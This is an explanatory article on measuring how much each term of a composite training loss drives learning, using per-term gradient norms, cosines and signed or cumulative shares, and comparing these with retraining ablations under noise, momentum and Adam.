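# Measuring how much each loss term drives training, as an alternative to ablation

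## What does it mean to measure a loss term's contribution, and why not simply remove the term?

Per-term gradient measurement estimates how much each part of a training objective contributes to the training of a machine-learning model. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, to lower a loss, which is a number that grows as the model's outputs get worse by some standard. Many objectives add several losses together. For instance, one may penalise wrong answers and another may penalise drift from an earlier version of the model. When the finished model is better than its predecessor, researchers want to know which loss produced the gain. They usually test this by removing one loss, training again and comparing the results. Per-term gradient measurement takes less compute because it records how each loss pushes the parameters during a single run. The two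 methods measure different things, and a loss's contribution can even be positive by one and negative by the other.

### Composite objectives

An objective with several losses has the form

L(θ) = w_1 L_1(θ) + w_2 L_2(θ) + … + w_K L_K(θ) = Σ_k w_k L_k(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, each L_k is a separate loss, and the weight w_k sets how much that loss counts. Each weighted summand is a loss term. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, use this form for networks that learn several tasks at once, typically with every weight equal to 1. It also covers training with an auxiliary loss, where the researcher cares only about the main task and adds a second loss in the hope that it will help the network learn useful representations. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*,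 point out that such a loss may help early in training and hurt later, while its weight usually stays constant.

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent therefore moves the parameters a small step the opposite way, computes the gradient again at the new position, and repeats this many times. Because the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, the gradient of the whole objective splits exactly:

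G = ∇L = Σ_k w_k ∇L_k = Σ_k g_k

Here g_k is the gradient of term k, with its weight already included, and G is the total gradient. Suppose one term has the gradient (3, 1) on two parameters and another has (−1, 2), so the total is (2, 3). Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 then moves the parameters by (−0.2, −0.3), of which (−0.3, −0.1) comes from the first term and (0.1, −0.2) from the second. Many optimizers rescale the gradient before applying it, so the update (the change to the parameters at one step) need not be parallel to G.

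The split is useful only for shared parameters, which receive gradients from more than one term. In the networks that Mueller and colleagues study, all tasks share an encoder but each has its own output layers, so the split is useful only for the encoder. In the glucose-forecasting model in *PMB-NN* (2026), one loss has no gradient on the physiological parameters and another has none on the neural weights, which leaves only two pairs of losses to compare.

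### Preference learning

Preference learning, which trains a language model on comparisons between responses, relies heavily on composite objectives. Each training example consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model maximises a reward minus a KL penalty, a term that grows as the model's output probabilities diverge from those of a fixed reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that dispenses with reinforcement learning and trains on the preferences directly. For one pair, in the notation of *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026), its loss is

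L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where π_θ is the probability under the model in training, π_ref the probability under the reference model, σ the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β a constant. The loss falls as the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model does. A separate KL penalty is optional here, since the reference model already builds the constraint into the loss, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

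DPO depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so the loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's likelihood falls more. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) saw this happen on grade-school mathematics problems in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. When they added the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response, multiplied by a weight α, the chosen responses became more likely over training. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) describes the likelihood term as an anchor for the chosen response and the DPO term as the part that widens the margin. The regularizer in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) has a similar purpose. With it, chosen responses kept roughly the same likelihood throughout DPO training.

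The objective in *Beyond Pairs* (2026) combines a preference loss, an optional anchoring term for known correct solutions, and an explicit KL penalty whose weight decays to zero over training. Gradients logged at the end of such a run would therefore show no contribution from the penalty, no matter how much it had affected training earlier.

For DPO with a likelihood term, we can separate part of the two terms' contributions mathematically. Both terms' gradients contain the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, so we can compare its multipliers. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) derive these in *Rethinking DPO* as β times a sigmoid for the DPO term and α for the likelihood term. At the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the likelihood term's multiplier on the chosen response is at least ten times as large as the DPO term's. The ratio grows as the model learns to distinguish the chosen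 response from the rejected one, because the sigmoid shrinks towards zero.

This result depends on how the researcher writes the likelihood term. Cho and colleagues sum it over the whole response, while Pang and colleagues divide it by the response's length. At the start of training the sigmoid equals one half, so the DPO multiplier is 0.05. For a response of 200 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), the length-normalised likelihood term's multiplier is 1/200, or 0.005, so the DPO term now has the larger multiplier even though α and β are the same.

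### Removing a term

According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), Newell introduced the word "ablation" to technical systems, for the practice of removing a component and observing how performance changes. In a retraining ablation of an objective, the researcher trains again from the same start without one term. The effect of removing the term is the difference in the final measure between the two trained models. *SLIME* (2026), for example, reports versions of a preference objective that each omit the term for chosen responses, the term for rejected responses or one of two margin components, with all other settings fixed.

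Pang and colleagues compared their first round of training with ordinary DPO on the same preference pairs. The model reached 73.1% on the GSM8K mathematics test with the likelihood term and 61.8% without it. This is strong evidence that the term mattered in their setting, but the result does not hold in every setting. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that adding a likelihood term to an iterative form of DPO made performance worse, and suggests that the term helps when the initial model substantially underfits its data. The effect of removing a term can also depend on the benchmark used to measure it. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), dropping a DPO-style auxiliary term slightly raised the win rate on AlpacaEval-2 but lowered peak accuracy on LM Harness.

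The main objection to ablation is the amount of compute it takes. Removing each of K terms once requires K + 1 training runs, counting the full one, and repeating them with different random seeds multiplies that number. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for each run that left out one component of its training recipe. Smaller projects face the same multiplication. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a run takes 240 to 288 GPU-hours, and each ablation takes about as many. Some teams use less compute by shortening the ablations. The main run in *RubricEM* (2026) took 10,368 GPU-hours and reached step 1,432, while the dedicated ablations stopped at step 600, after about a week on 16 GPUs each.

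### One run instead of several

Each loss term's gradient can be computed separately in any training run, with some extra computation. *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* (2026) describes a typical setup. Every 100 steps, the training program computes the gradients of two losses on the shared encoder for the same batch of data and records their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, without changing any parameters. The average cosines were between 0.02 and 0.04, and 34 to 41% of the individual readings were negative. The two gradients were therefore nearly at right angles on average, and the losses sometimes helped and sometimes opposed each other. These readings don't measure task performance, which the researchers measured separately.

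Three measures are in common use. A term's norm share is the norm, or length, of its gradient divided by the sum of the norms of all the terms' gradients. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between a term's gradient and either the total gradient or another term's gradient. It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed. The signed share is the fraction of the total gradient that a term supplies along the total gradient's direction. The cumulative share is the same fraction calculated for the whole parameter change over training.

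All of these measures describe what a term did in the actual run, alongside the other terms. Ablation tests how the run would have ended without the term.

An example from Du and colleagues, with a single parameter θ, makes the difference concrete. The main loss is (θ − 10)², which is lowest at 10, and the auxiliary loss is θ², which is lowest at 0. At θ = −20 both gradients push θ to the right. At θ = 5 they push in opposite directions. Their two functions also make a run short enough to check by hand. Starting from −20, with equal weights and a step size of 0.1, ten steps of gradient descent give these results:

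| Run | Movement due to the main term | Movement due to the auxiliary term | Final θ | Final main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | +22.4 | +2.4 | 4.8 | 26.5 |
| Main term only | +26.8 | none | 6.8 | 10.4 |

In the full run, the auxiliary term supplied about a tenth of θ's movement towards 10. Yet without the term, θ would have ended closer to 10, and the main loss would have been less than half as large. The term's net contribution was positive because it increased θ while θ was negative and decreased it afterwards, and the increases were larger in total. Without the term, θ lags at first, so the gradient of the main loss stays steeper for longer and the main term moves θ further than it did in the full run. Measurements of the full run don't include this extra movement because it didn't happen in that run.

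The result of an ablation also depends on when training stops. After seven steps the run with both terms is still ahead, at 4.3 against 3.7, so an ablation stopped there would suggest keeping the auxiliary term, but after eight steps the run without it is ahead.

### When the two answers agree

Accounting and the counterfactual give the same answer if everything is linear in the terms. Suppose that term k moves the parameters by the same d_k over the run whichever other terms are present, and that the final measure M is linear in the parameters, so that a total movement d changes it by a·d for some fixed vector a. The full run then changes M by a·(d_1 + … + d_K). The run without term k changes M by that amount minus a·d_k, which is the term's entry in the accounts. The one-parameter example does not meet the first condition, because each gradient is a straight-line function of θ and would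 have to be constant for one term's movement to be independent of the other's.

The geneticist Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, illustrates the same difficulty in another field with two workers building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each worker's bricks fairly measures what each contributed. If one mixes mortar while the other lays bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick doesn't show whose work mattered more. Gradients are easier to compare in one respect, because they share a unit and add up exactly at every step. But they add up to a movement of the parameters, and the value of one term's share of that movement can still depend on what the other terms did.

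In air-quality research, Clappier, Belis and colleagues (2017), in *Source apportionment and sensitivity analysis*, distinguish a source's "contribution" to pollution from the "impact" of changing its emissions. In their example, homes and industry each emit 100 units of particles directly, plus gases that form another 50 units each when they react with ammonia from farms. All three sources together produce 300 units. Farms alone produce none, yet removing them lowers the total by 100. Removing homes lowers it by 150, and so does removing industry. These three reductions sum to 400, which is 100 more than the total. The excess comes from interaction, the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. Particles that need both farms and another source are counted twice, once for each source. Clappier and colleagues recommend estimating the nonlinearity before choosing a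 method, and they accept the simpler calculations where the nonlinearity is mild.

The result of training a neural network is not linear in the loss terms. Each gradient depends on the current parameters, which all the terms have changed, and a measure such as test accuracy is not a linear function of the parameters. In reinforcement learning and iterative preference learning, the training data also change with the model. For example, Pang and colleagues used the model from each round to write the responses for the next round's preference pairs, so removing a term in the first round would also change the examples on which the remaining terms are computed in the second.

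## How are the norm, the cosine and the projection computed, and what does each tell you?

Norm share, alignment and signed share all use the per-term gradients g_1, …, g_K from a single training step. In the formulas below, ‖g‖ is the length of the vector g, and the dot product g·h is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of g and h.

norm share of term k = ‖g_k‖ / (‖g_1‖ + … + ‖g_K‖)

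alignment of term k with the total = g_k·G / (‖g_k‖ ‖G‖)

signed share of term k = g_k·G / ‖G‖²

For the cosine between two terms, the other term's gradient takes the place of G in the alignment formula.

Suppose a model has two parameters and two loss terms, with g_1 = (3, 0) and g_2 = (−1, 1), so G = (2, 1). The lengths of g_1, g_2 and G are 3, about 1.41 and about 2.24. The dot products of g_1 and g_2 with G are 6 and −1.

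| Term | Gradient | Norm share | Cosine with G | Signed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 0.68 | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 0.32 | −0.32 | −0.2 |

Term 2's norm share is about a third. Its signed share is negative because, on balance, it pushes the parameters against the direction gradient descent moves them. Term 1's signed share exceeds 1 by the same amount, since the two signed shares sum to 1.

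The signed share equals the cosine between g_k and G times ‖g_k‖/‖G‖, so it combines direction with size. A small gradient-descent step of size η changes term k's weighted loss by about −η g_k·G and the total loss by about −η‖G‖², and the signed share is the ratio of the first change to the second. If term 2 has a signed share of −0.2, the step raises its weighted loss by about a fifth of the amount by which the total falls.

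### What each number leaves out

Norm share doesn't measure direction. Two equal and opposite gradients have norm shares of 50% each, although together they don't move the parameters. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026), a paper on a language model architecture, makes the same point about the components of a network's internal state. It describes a ratio of their sizes as a relative amplitude, "not an additive percentage of causal contribution".

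A tiny norm share doesn't mean a term is unimportant, either. *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* logs two losses, Align and Cross. Their median gradient norms on the shared encoder were 6.3 for Align and 0.043 for Cross, before applying the loss weights of 1 and 0.1. Cross's weighted gradient was therefore about 1,500 times shorter than Align's. Yet the average prediction error was 0.110 with both losses and 0.123 with Align alone. The improvement from adding Cross varied widely across the three training runs, with error reductions of 23%, 8% and 0.1%. Cross also trains a predictor outside the encoder, and the logged norms don't cover its parameters.

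A cosine, by contrast, contains no information about size. Multiplying one loss's weight by 100 leaves its cosine with every other single term unchanged. Its cosine with the total does change, because the total includes the term itself:

g_k·G = ‖g_k‖² + Σ_{j≠k} g_k·g_j

The part ‖g_k‖² is always positive, and it is largest for the term with the largest gradient. The gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, yet their cosines with their sum are 0.95 and 0.32. In the worked example, the two terms conflict, with a cosine of −0.71 between them, yet term 1 has a cosine of 0.89 with the total. The cosine between g_k and G − g_k, the sum of the other terms' gradients, shows whether a term agrees with the others.

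A term's cosine with the total also depends on the number of terms. If K gradients have equal length and are all at right angles, each has a cosine of 1/√K with the total, which is 0.71 for two terms, 0.5 for four and 0.32 for ten. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore below this value in an objective with two terms but above it in one with ten. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) similarly reports that, in simulations of methods that combine task gradients, the average cosine between the combined update and the task gradients fell as the number of tasks grew.

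The cosine between each loss's gradient and the combined step is most useful for comparing ways of combining the same gradients. *Lantern* (2026) trains a diffusion model to simulate calorimeters, which measure particle energies, and adds an auxiliary loss on the energy in each cell. With its own rule for blending the two gradients, the step had a cosine of 0.71 with the main gradient and 0.21 with the auxiliary one. Two of the rival methods weight both gradients equally, and their steps had equal cosines with the two gradients in every run.

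Researchers often reduce the cosine between two terms' gradients to a yes-or-no label. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counts a pair of gradients as conflicting if their cosine is negative, whether it is −0.01 or −0.9, and reports the percentage of conflicting pairs in each epoch (a pass through the training data).

A strongly negative cosine can be a normal sign of convergence. At the minimum of a sum of two losses, the total gradient is zero, so g_1 = −g_2 and the cosine is −1, unless both gradients vanish. In *PMB-NN*, one loss pulls the network's forecast towards measured glucose and the other towards a physiological model's forecast, so their gradients tend to oppose each other when the network's forecast lies between the two. Their median cosine was −0.90 on recordings with background-insulin data and −0.83 on those without it. On the recordings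 without it, PMB-NN still had the lowest median error of six models at 30 and 60 minutes.

Cosines can also change sign during a run, which a single average over training would not show. *Hybrid Physics-AI Framework of Body Center of Mass Dynamics from Wrist-Worn Sensors* (Que, Breschi and Wang, 2026) tracked a data-fitting loss and a loss for disagreement with a physical model. In one set-up, the cosine began between about 0.3 and 0.8, became slightly negative after 20 to 30 epochs, and settled between −0.1 and −0.3 for most activities.

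Signed shares account for both size and direction, but they become unstable when the terms nearly cancel. If one gradient is 1 and the other is −0.9 along the same line, the signed shares are 10 and −9. If the second gradient changes to −0.95, they become 20 and −19. *GRAIN* (2026), which studies gradients from groups of training examples, identifies this cancellation by a small net gradient and negative cosines between groups. The same check works for loss terms, so a log of signed shares should include ‖G‖ and the cosines between terms.

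A signed share also omits the part of a term's gradient that is perpendicular to the total gradient. In the worked example, the perpendicular parts are (0.6, −1.2) for term 1 and (−0.6, 1.2) for term 2. They cancel, so they don't affect this step. But the perpendicular part is most of term 2's gradient, and nothing would cancel it if term 1 were absent.

### Computing the gradients during training

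An ordinary training step runs the network forward on a batch of data to compute the loss, then runs a backward pass through the recorded calculation, or graph, to compute the gradient. To measure K terms, the training program runs the network forward once, computes the K losses and runs a separate backward pass from each weighted loss. The PyTorch library normally frees the graph after one backward pass, so the program must make it keep the graph until the last backward pass, which uses memory for longer.

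PyTorch also adds each new gradient to the stored one instead of replacing it. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Obtaining gradients w.r.t. summand in a linear combination of loss functions* demonstrates the resulting error on a network with one weight. The two losses have gradients of −1.915 and 4.518. If the program doesn't clear the stored gradient between passes, the second reading is 2.603, which is the total gradient instead of the second term's. The user who started the thread had a different problem: a stray command had detached part of the second loss from the graph, so its gradient on the layer in question was correctly measured as zero.

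Comparing the sum of the per-term gradients with the gradient of the whole loss will reveal an accumulation error but not a detached loss, because detaching removes the same gradient contribution from both.

Each term's gradient must also be computed on the same network. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off randomly chosen units in each forward pass. With a single forward pass, the same units are off for every term, but if the terms need separate passes, the program has to reset the random-number generator to the same state before each one. It should also restore the generator afterwards, or the logging will change the rest of the run. The program in *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* restores the generator and the network's training mode. It also counts gradients of zero length separately, since they have no direction and therefore no cosine.

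The program can save just the K × K table of dot products M_ij = g_i·g_j, because all three measures follow from it. The diagonal contains the squared norms, each row sums to g_k·G, and the whole table sums to ‖G‖². In the worked example, the rows are (9, −3) and (−3, 2), which sum to 6 and −1, for a total of 5, so the signed shares are 6/5 and −1/5. Filling in the whole table requires holding all K gradients in memory at once, and for a model with seven billion parameters each takes 28 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. If the cosines between pairs aren't needed, the program only has to hold G and one per-term gradient at a time.

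Measuring fewer parameters reduces the memory further. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares gradients from different datasets using only one entry in five, and the resulting cosines had a correlation above 0.98 with those from the full gradients. When a team trains only adapters (small matrices added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed), only the adapters have gradients to measure. When all the parameters are being trained, measuring just a few layers is riskier, because a term may dominate in some layers and hardly affect others. A single figure for the whole network can also hide differences between layers, because the layers with the most parameters can dominate it. *Cockpit* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021) gives an example of two networks with similar overall distributions of gradient values, where a layer-by-layer view showed that several layers of one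 network had gradients close to zero.

Large models train on many devices, and the correct way to combine the results depends on how the work is split. If each device holds a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch, the program must average each term's gradient vector across devices before taking norms or dot products, because the norm of an average is generally smaller than the average of the norms. The same rule applies when one device processes a batch in several pieces. If each device holds some of the parameters, with gradients for the full batch, the program can compute dot products on each device and sum them.

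All devices also have to take the measurement at the same training step, because the operation that combines their results waits for every device. In the trainer that *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* describes, each device runs diagnostics on a schedule set by its own clock, and the paper lists synchronised scheduling among the points that need attention. Scheduling the measurement by step count instead keeps the devices in sync.

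### Cost and existing tools

With four loss terms, each measurement takes four extra backward passes, so measuring every 100 steps adds about 4% to the backward compute. The percentage increase in total compute is smaller because the forward passes stay the same. Using the sum of the per-term gradients for the training step reduces the extra passes from four to three, but measuring at every step would still quadruple the backward compute.

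Cockpit, a tool that Schneider and colleagues built for monitoring training in PyTorch, records a broader set of measurements: the norm of the total gradient, the size of each update, the noise in the batch and several measures of the loss's curvature. On a small image-classification network, most measurements that used only gradients each added at most about 25% to the running time when taken at every step. Recording the full set every 64 steps slowed training by an acceptable amount, and recording it once per epoch added almost no time. Schneider and colleagues also suggest spacing the measurements logarithmically, with more of them early in training, when conditions change quickly.

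Cockpit's list of quantities doesn't include a split by loss term, though users can add their own quantities. Its inner product test applies the signed-share formula to individual training examples instead. According to the supplement to *COCKPIT*, the test computes g_n·g_B / ‖g_B‖², where g_n is the gradient from one example and g_B is the average gradient over the batch. These values average 1 across the batch, just as the signed shares of the loss terms sum to 1, and their spread indicates how much the examples' gradients differ along g_B.

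### Minibatch noise

A batch is a small sample of the training data, so its gradient is only an estimate of the gradient over all the data. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) describes it as a noisy estimate whose variance is inversely proportional to the batch size B. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) gives the derivation: if the noise from one example has covariance Σ, then the average of B independent examples has covariance Σ/B. Let g_k now stand for the true gradient of term k and ĝ_k for its batch estimate. Then

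E‖ĝ_k‖² = ‖g_k‖² + tr(Σ_k)/B

where E is the average over possible batches and tr(Σ_k) is the sum of the variances of all the gradient's entries for one example. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) adds a correction for a finite dataset of N examples, which multiplies the noise by (N − B)/(N − 1). The noise then disappears when the batch is the whole dataset.

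Noise therefore makes a term look larger than it is. Suppose two loss terms both have true gradients of length 1, and the noise variance tr(Σ_k)/B is 0 for one and 3 for the other. The noisy term's typical measured length is √(1 + 3) = 2, so its norm share is about two-thirds instead of a half.

Signed shares have the same problem, because each term's noise is also part of the measured total. Suppose one term has a true gradient of zero and a noise variance of 1, and another has a noiseless gradient of length 1. With many parameters, the noise is almost perpendicular to the other gradient, so the squared length of the total is about 2 and the pure-noise term has a signed share of about one half.

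If two loss terms use independent samples, sampling noise leaves the expected dot product of their gradients unchanged but lengthens both gradients, so the cosine shrinks towards zero. For example, if two gradients have length 1 and a true cosine of 0.8, noise with a variance of 3 in each would reduce the measured cosine to about 0.2. If the terms use the same examples, their noise is usually correlated and can push the cosine in either direction.

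This makes a cosine near zero hard to interpret. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) found an average cosine of 0.002, with a spread of 0.026, between the gradients for electrical resistivity and for whether an alloy is amorphous, and concluded that the tasks are essentially orthogonal. They may be, but noise alone could also produce a cosine near zero. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) compared cosines between tasks with molecular data to empirical relationships between those tasks. The match weakened as the tasks shared fewer molecules, and below 30% overlap it was no longer statistically significant. Apart from noise, two sets of molecules can differ systematically, and then the cosine partly measures the difference between the datasets.

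A useful check is to compute the cosine between the same term's gradients on two separate batches. If this is also close to zero, a cosine near zero between two different terms is weak evidence about how they relate. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) made a similar comparison and found no sign that gradients from different samples were better aligned than gradients from different tasks.

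Noise can be reduced by holding the parameters fixed and averaging each term's gradient vector over several batches before computing norms and cosines. Averaging the norms from individual batches doesn't help, because noise has already made each one too large. In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, averaging gradients over the batch first changed the cosines, which the paper attributes to the noise averaging out.

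*Decentralized Instruction Tuning* gives an idea of how many examples this takes. On 100 vision-and-language tasks, the average gradient over 200 examples had a mean cosine of 0.847 with the average over 1,000, and larger samples brought diminishing returns. If the 1,000-example gradient were exact and the variance of the noise were inversely proportional to the sample size, the cosine for 32 examples would be only about 0.54. Averaging over eight batches takes eight times as much compute per measurement, so the extra backward compute in the earlier example rises from 4% to 32%, and the extra forward passes add more. Measuring every 800 steps brings the extra backward compute back down to 4%.

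Cockpit's norm test can check whether averaging is necessary. It estimates the noise variance of the batch gradient from the spread of the individual examples' gradients and divides it by the squared norm of the batch gradient. According to the supplement to *COCKPIT*, Byrd and colleagues, who introduced the test, increased the batch size when this ratio exceeded 0.81. A batch could therefore pass even if noise made up about four-fifths of its gradient's squared norm. That may be acceptable for training, but it is too much for comparing the norms of loss terms. The test also needs a separate gradient for every example, which is not well defined in networks with batch normalisation because each example's output depends on the rest of its batch.

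Whether to remove the noise depends on the question. An account of a single step should keep it, because the noisy batch gradient moved the parameters, and should also include any rescaling by an optimizer such as Adam. A claim that a term consistently pushes the model in some direction is about the true gradient, which has to be estimated by averaging over batches.

### The choice of terms

Finally, the shares depend on how the researcher divides the objective into terms. For any function h of the parameters,

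L_1 + L_2 = (L_1 + h) + (L_2 − h)

The total gradient is the same on both sides, so training is identical, but the per-term gradients differ by ∇h. If ∇h = (−2, 0) in the worked example, the per-term gradients change from (3, 0) and (−1, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 1), while G remains (2, 1). Term 2's norm share rises from 0.32 to 0.59 and its cosine with the total from −0.32 to 0.95. Its signed share rises from −0.2 to 0.6, so it now contributes most of the update instead of slightly opposing it.

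Such choices arise in ordinary objectives. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty has two parts. One rewards entropy (randomness) in the model's outputs, and the other rewards outputs that are likely under the reference model. If the objective also contains a separate entropy bonus, a researcher could count all the entropy as one term or leave part of it in the KL penalty. Similarly, a researcher could treat the DPO gradient as one term or split it into a part for the chosen response and a part for the rejected response.

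Researchers sometimes combine several losses and measure them as one term. The "mechanistic" loss that Que and colleagues log is the sum of a prediction error and a constraint on the rotation parameters. *RST* (2026) adds a loss to a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, and compares it with the reconstruction loss and the KL penalty combined. It logs the ratio of the two weighted norms, which averaged about 0.30 to 0.44 in early runs, and says the measurements support a "local optimization interpretation only". If the reconstruction and KL gradients partly cancel, their combined norm is smaller than the sum of their separate norms, which makes the added loss look larger by comparison.

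Signed shares work better when terms are merged, because the merged term's signed share is always the sum of the separate shares. But they are no less sensitive to moving h from one term to another.

For comparison with ablation, it is natural to divide the loss into the terms a researcher might remove or reweight. Retraining results also depend on how the loss is divided. If L_1 + L_2 is instead split into L_1 + h and L_2 − h, removing the second term leaves L_1 + h rather than L_1, which is a different objective and may produce a different model.

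## How much of the actual parameter change does a term drive once the optimizer has acted?

Signed shares divide up the total gradient, but an optimizer may rescale that gradient, change its direction or mix in gradients from earlier steps before updating the parameters. To find how much of the actual parameter change a term drove, researchers have to split each update among the loss terms and add up each term's part over the run.

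### Plain gradient descent

In plain gradient descent, the update at step t is −η_t G_t, where η_t is the step size. Since G_t is the sum of the per-term gradients, the whole movement from the initial parameters θ_0 to the final parameters θ_T also splits exactly:

θ_T − θ_0 = Σ_k D_k, where D_k = −Σ_t η_t g_{k,t}

D_k is term k's displacement, the sum of all the movements that its gradients produced. Projecting it onto the total movement gives the cumulative share:

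cumulative share of term k = D_k·(θ_T − θ_0) / ‖θ_T − θ_0‖²

In the earlier run with one parameter, the cumulative shares are 0.90 for the main term and 0.10 for the auxiliary term. The auxiliary term moved θ by +6.9 while θ was negative and by −4.5 afterwards, and its share is based only on the net movement of +2.4.

A lot of movement can cancel in this way, so a term that pushes parameters hard in both directions can have a cumulative share near zero. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tracked every parameter of several small networks during training and found that, in one image classifier, the average weight reversed direction once every 6.7 steps.

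The share also depends on how the network is parameterised. Lan and colleagues point out this weakness in measures of parameter motion generally. In a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged), doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next does not change the outputs. Suppose one term moved a weight in the first layer by 3 and another moved a weight in the second layer by 3, so each has a cumulative share of 0.5. With the rescaled weights, the movements in the same run are 6 and 1.5, and the shares are 0.94 and 0.06.

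### Momentum

Most optimizers smooth out batch noise by moving along a running sum of gradients. With a momentum coefficient β, often 0.9, the rule is

m_t = β m_{t−1} + G_t

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η m_t

The split stays exact if the training program keeps a separate buffer for each term, m_{k,t} = β m_{k,t−1} + g_{k,t}, because these buffers always sum to m_t. Term k's displacement is then the sum of −η m_{k,t} over the run.

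With momentum, a gradient keeps moving the parameters after the step that produced it. At β = 0.9, its effect shrinks by a tenth per step and eventually adds up to ten times the initial movement. If a loss term's weight dropped to zero during training, the term's momentum buffer would still be about a third of its former size ten steps later.

In *Efficient Training of Multi-task Neural Solver for Combinatorial Optimization*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2023) train one network on several types of problem, choosing one type per step, and credit the whole momentum step to that type. This gives them a convenient signal for choosing what to train next. But if successive gradients are similar in size and direction, the current one makes up only a tenth of the momentum, so most of the movement may come from problems the network trained on earlier. Keeping a separate momentum buffer for each type avoids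 this misattribution.

Past gradients can also make the update oppose a term that the current total gradient would reduce. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) demonstrates this with physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve a differential equation by minimising one loss for the equation and others for its boundary and initial conditions. At each step, the experiment combined the per-term gradients into a direction that opposed none of them, then checked whether the optimizer's update opposed any. The update never did so with plain gradient descent, but with momentum it did in 51.3 to 86.3% of steps, depending on the equation and the number of loss terms.

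Conflict rates were 12.8 to 64.6% for Adam, which combines momentum with a separate scaling for each parameter, and at most 24.7% for RMSProp, which uses similar scaling without momentum. This suggests that past gradients caused much of the conflict under Adam, although the two optimizers also followed different paths through training. The conflicts also seem to affect accuracy, since the average error fell in every setting when the program corrected the update to remove them.

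An update may oppose a term's current gradient because the term's own earlier gradients pointed the other way, rather than because of another term. Separate buffers for each term would show whether they did. *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that momentum reduced the update's alignment with the current gradients of both tasks in a network for street scenes, but kept the two alignments fairly balanced.

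### Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter. The first moment averages the gradients, and the second moment averages their squares:

m_t = β_1 m_{t−1} + (1 − β_1) G_t

v_t = β_2 v_{t−1} + (1 − β_2) G_t²

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

The hats indicate a correction for starting both averages at zero, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Squares, square roots and divisions apply to each parameter separately.

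The first moment splits by term, just as ordinary momentum does. The second moment doesn't, because the square of a sum includes products of different terms' gradients. With two terms, G² = g_1² + 2g_1g_2 + g_2², and the middle part belongs to neither term alone. The accounts can still add up if the program records the scaling that Adam actually used, s_t = 1/(√v̂_t + ε), and applies it to every term:

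u_{k,t} = −η s_t m̂_{k,t}

These parts sum exactly to Adam's update. However, they treat s_t as given, although every term helped to determine it.

Wang and colleagues also use a shared second moment when they extend their method to Adam. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar fixed-state assumption to credit individual training examples instead of loss terms. In one comparison within an Adam run, its scores correlated above 0.99 with the measured effect of each example on a single step. Scores based on plain gradient descent correlated at 0.84, and the paper reports correlations as low as 0.11 for them elsewhere. This is evidence for including Adam's scaling when measuring each term's contribution, but it covers single steps, not whole runs.

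The scaling can even change the sign of a term's share. In the earlier example with gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 1), term 2 had a signed share of −0.2 of the total gradient (2, 1). On Adam's first step, v̂ equals G², so the scaling is (1/2, 1) and the update is proportional to (1, 1). The terms contribute (1.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1) to this update, so term 2's signed share of it is 0.25.

*Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes Adam as rescaling a mixture of gradients without changing its composition. That is true within each parameter, where Adam scales every term equally, but the composition of the whole vector can change because Adam scales different parameters differently. In the example, it gives more weight to the second parameter, which only term 2 moves.

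### What happens to Adam's steps when a term is missing

Suppose one parameter receives a constant gradient of 1 from the main term and 9 from the auxiliary term. The total gradient is 10, so m̂ and √v̂ both settle at 10 and Adam moves the parameter by about η per step. The main term contributes 0.1η of this and the auxiliary term 0.9η.

Without the auxiliary term, m̂ and √v̂ both settle at 1, so Adam still moves the parameter by about η per step. The main term now contributes all of that movement, ten times as much as before. Removing the auxiliary term leaves the parameter's movement unchanged, even though that term had a 90% share.

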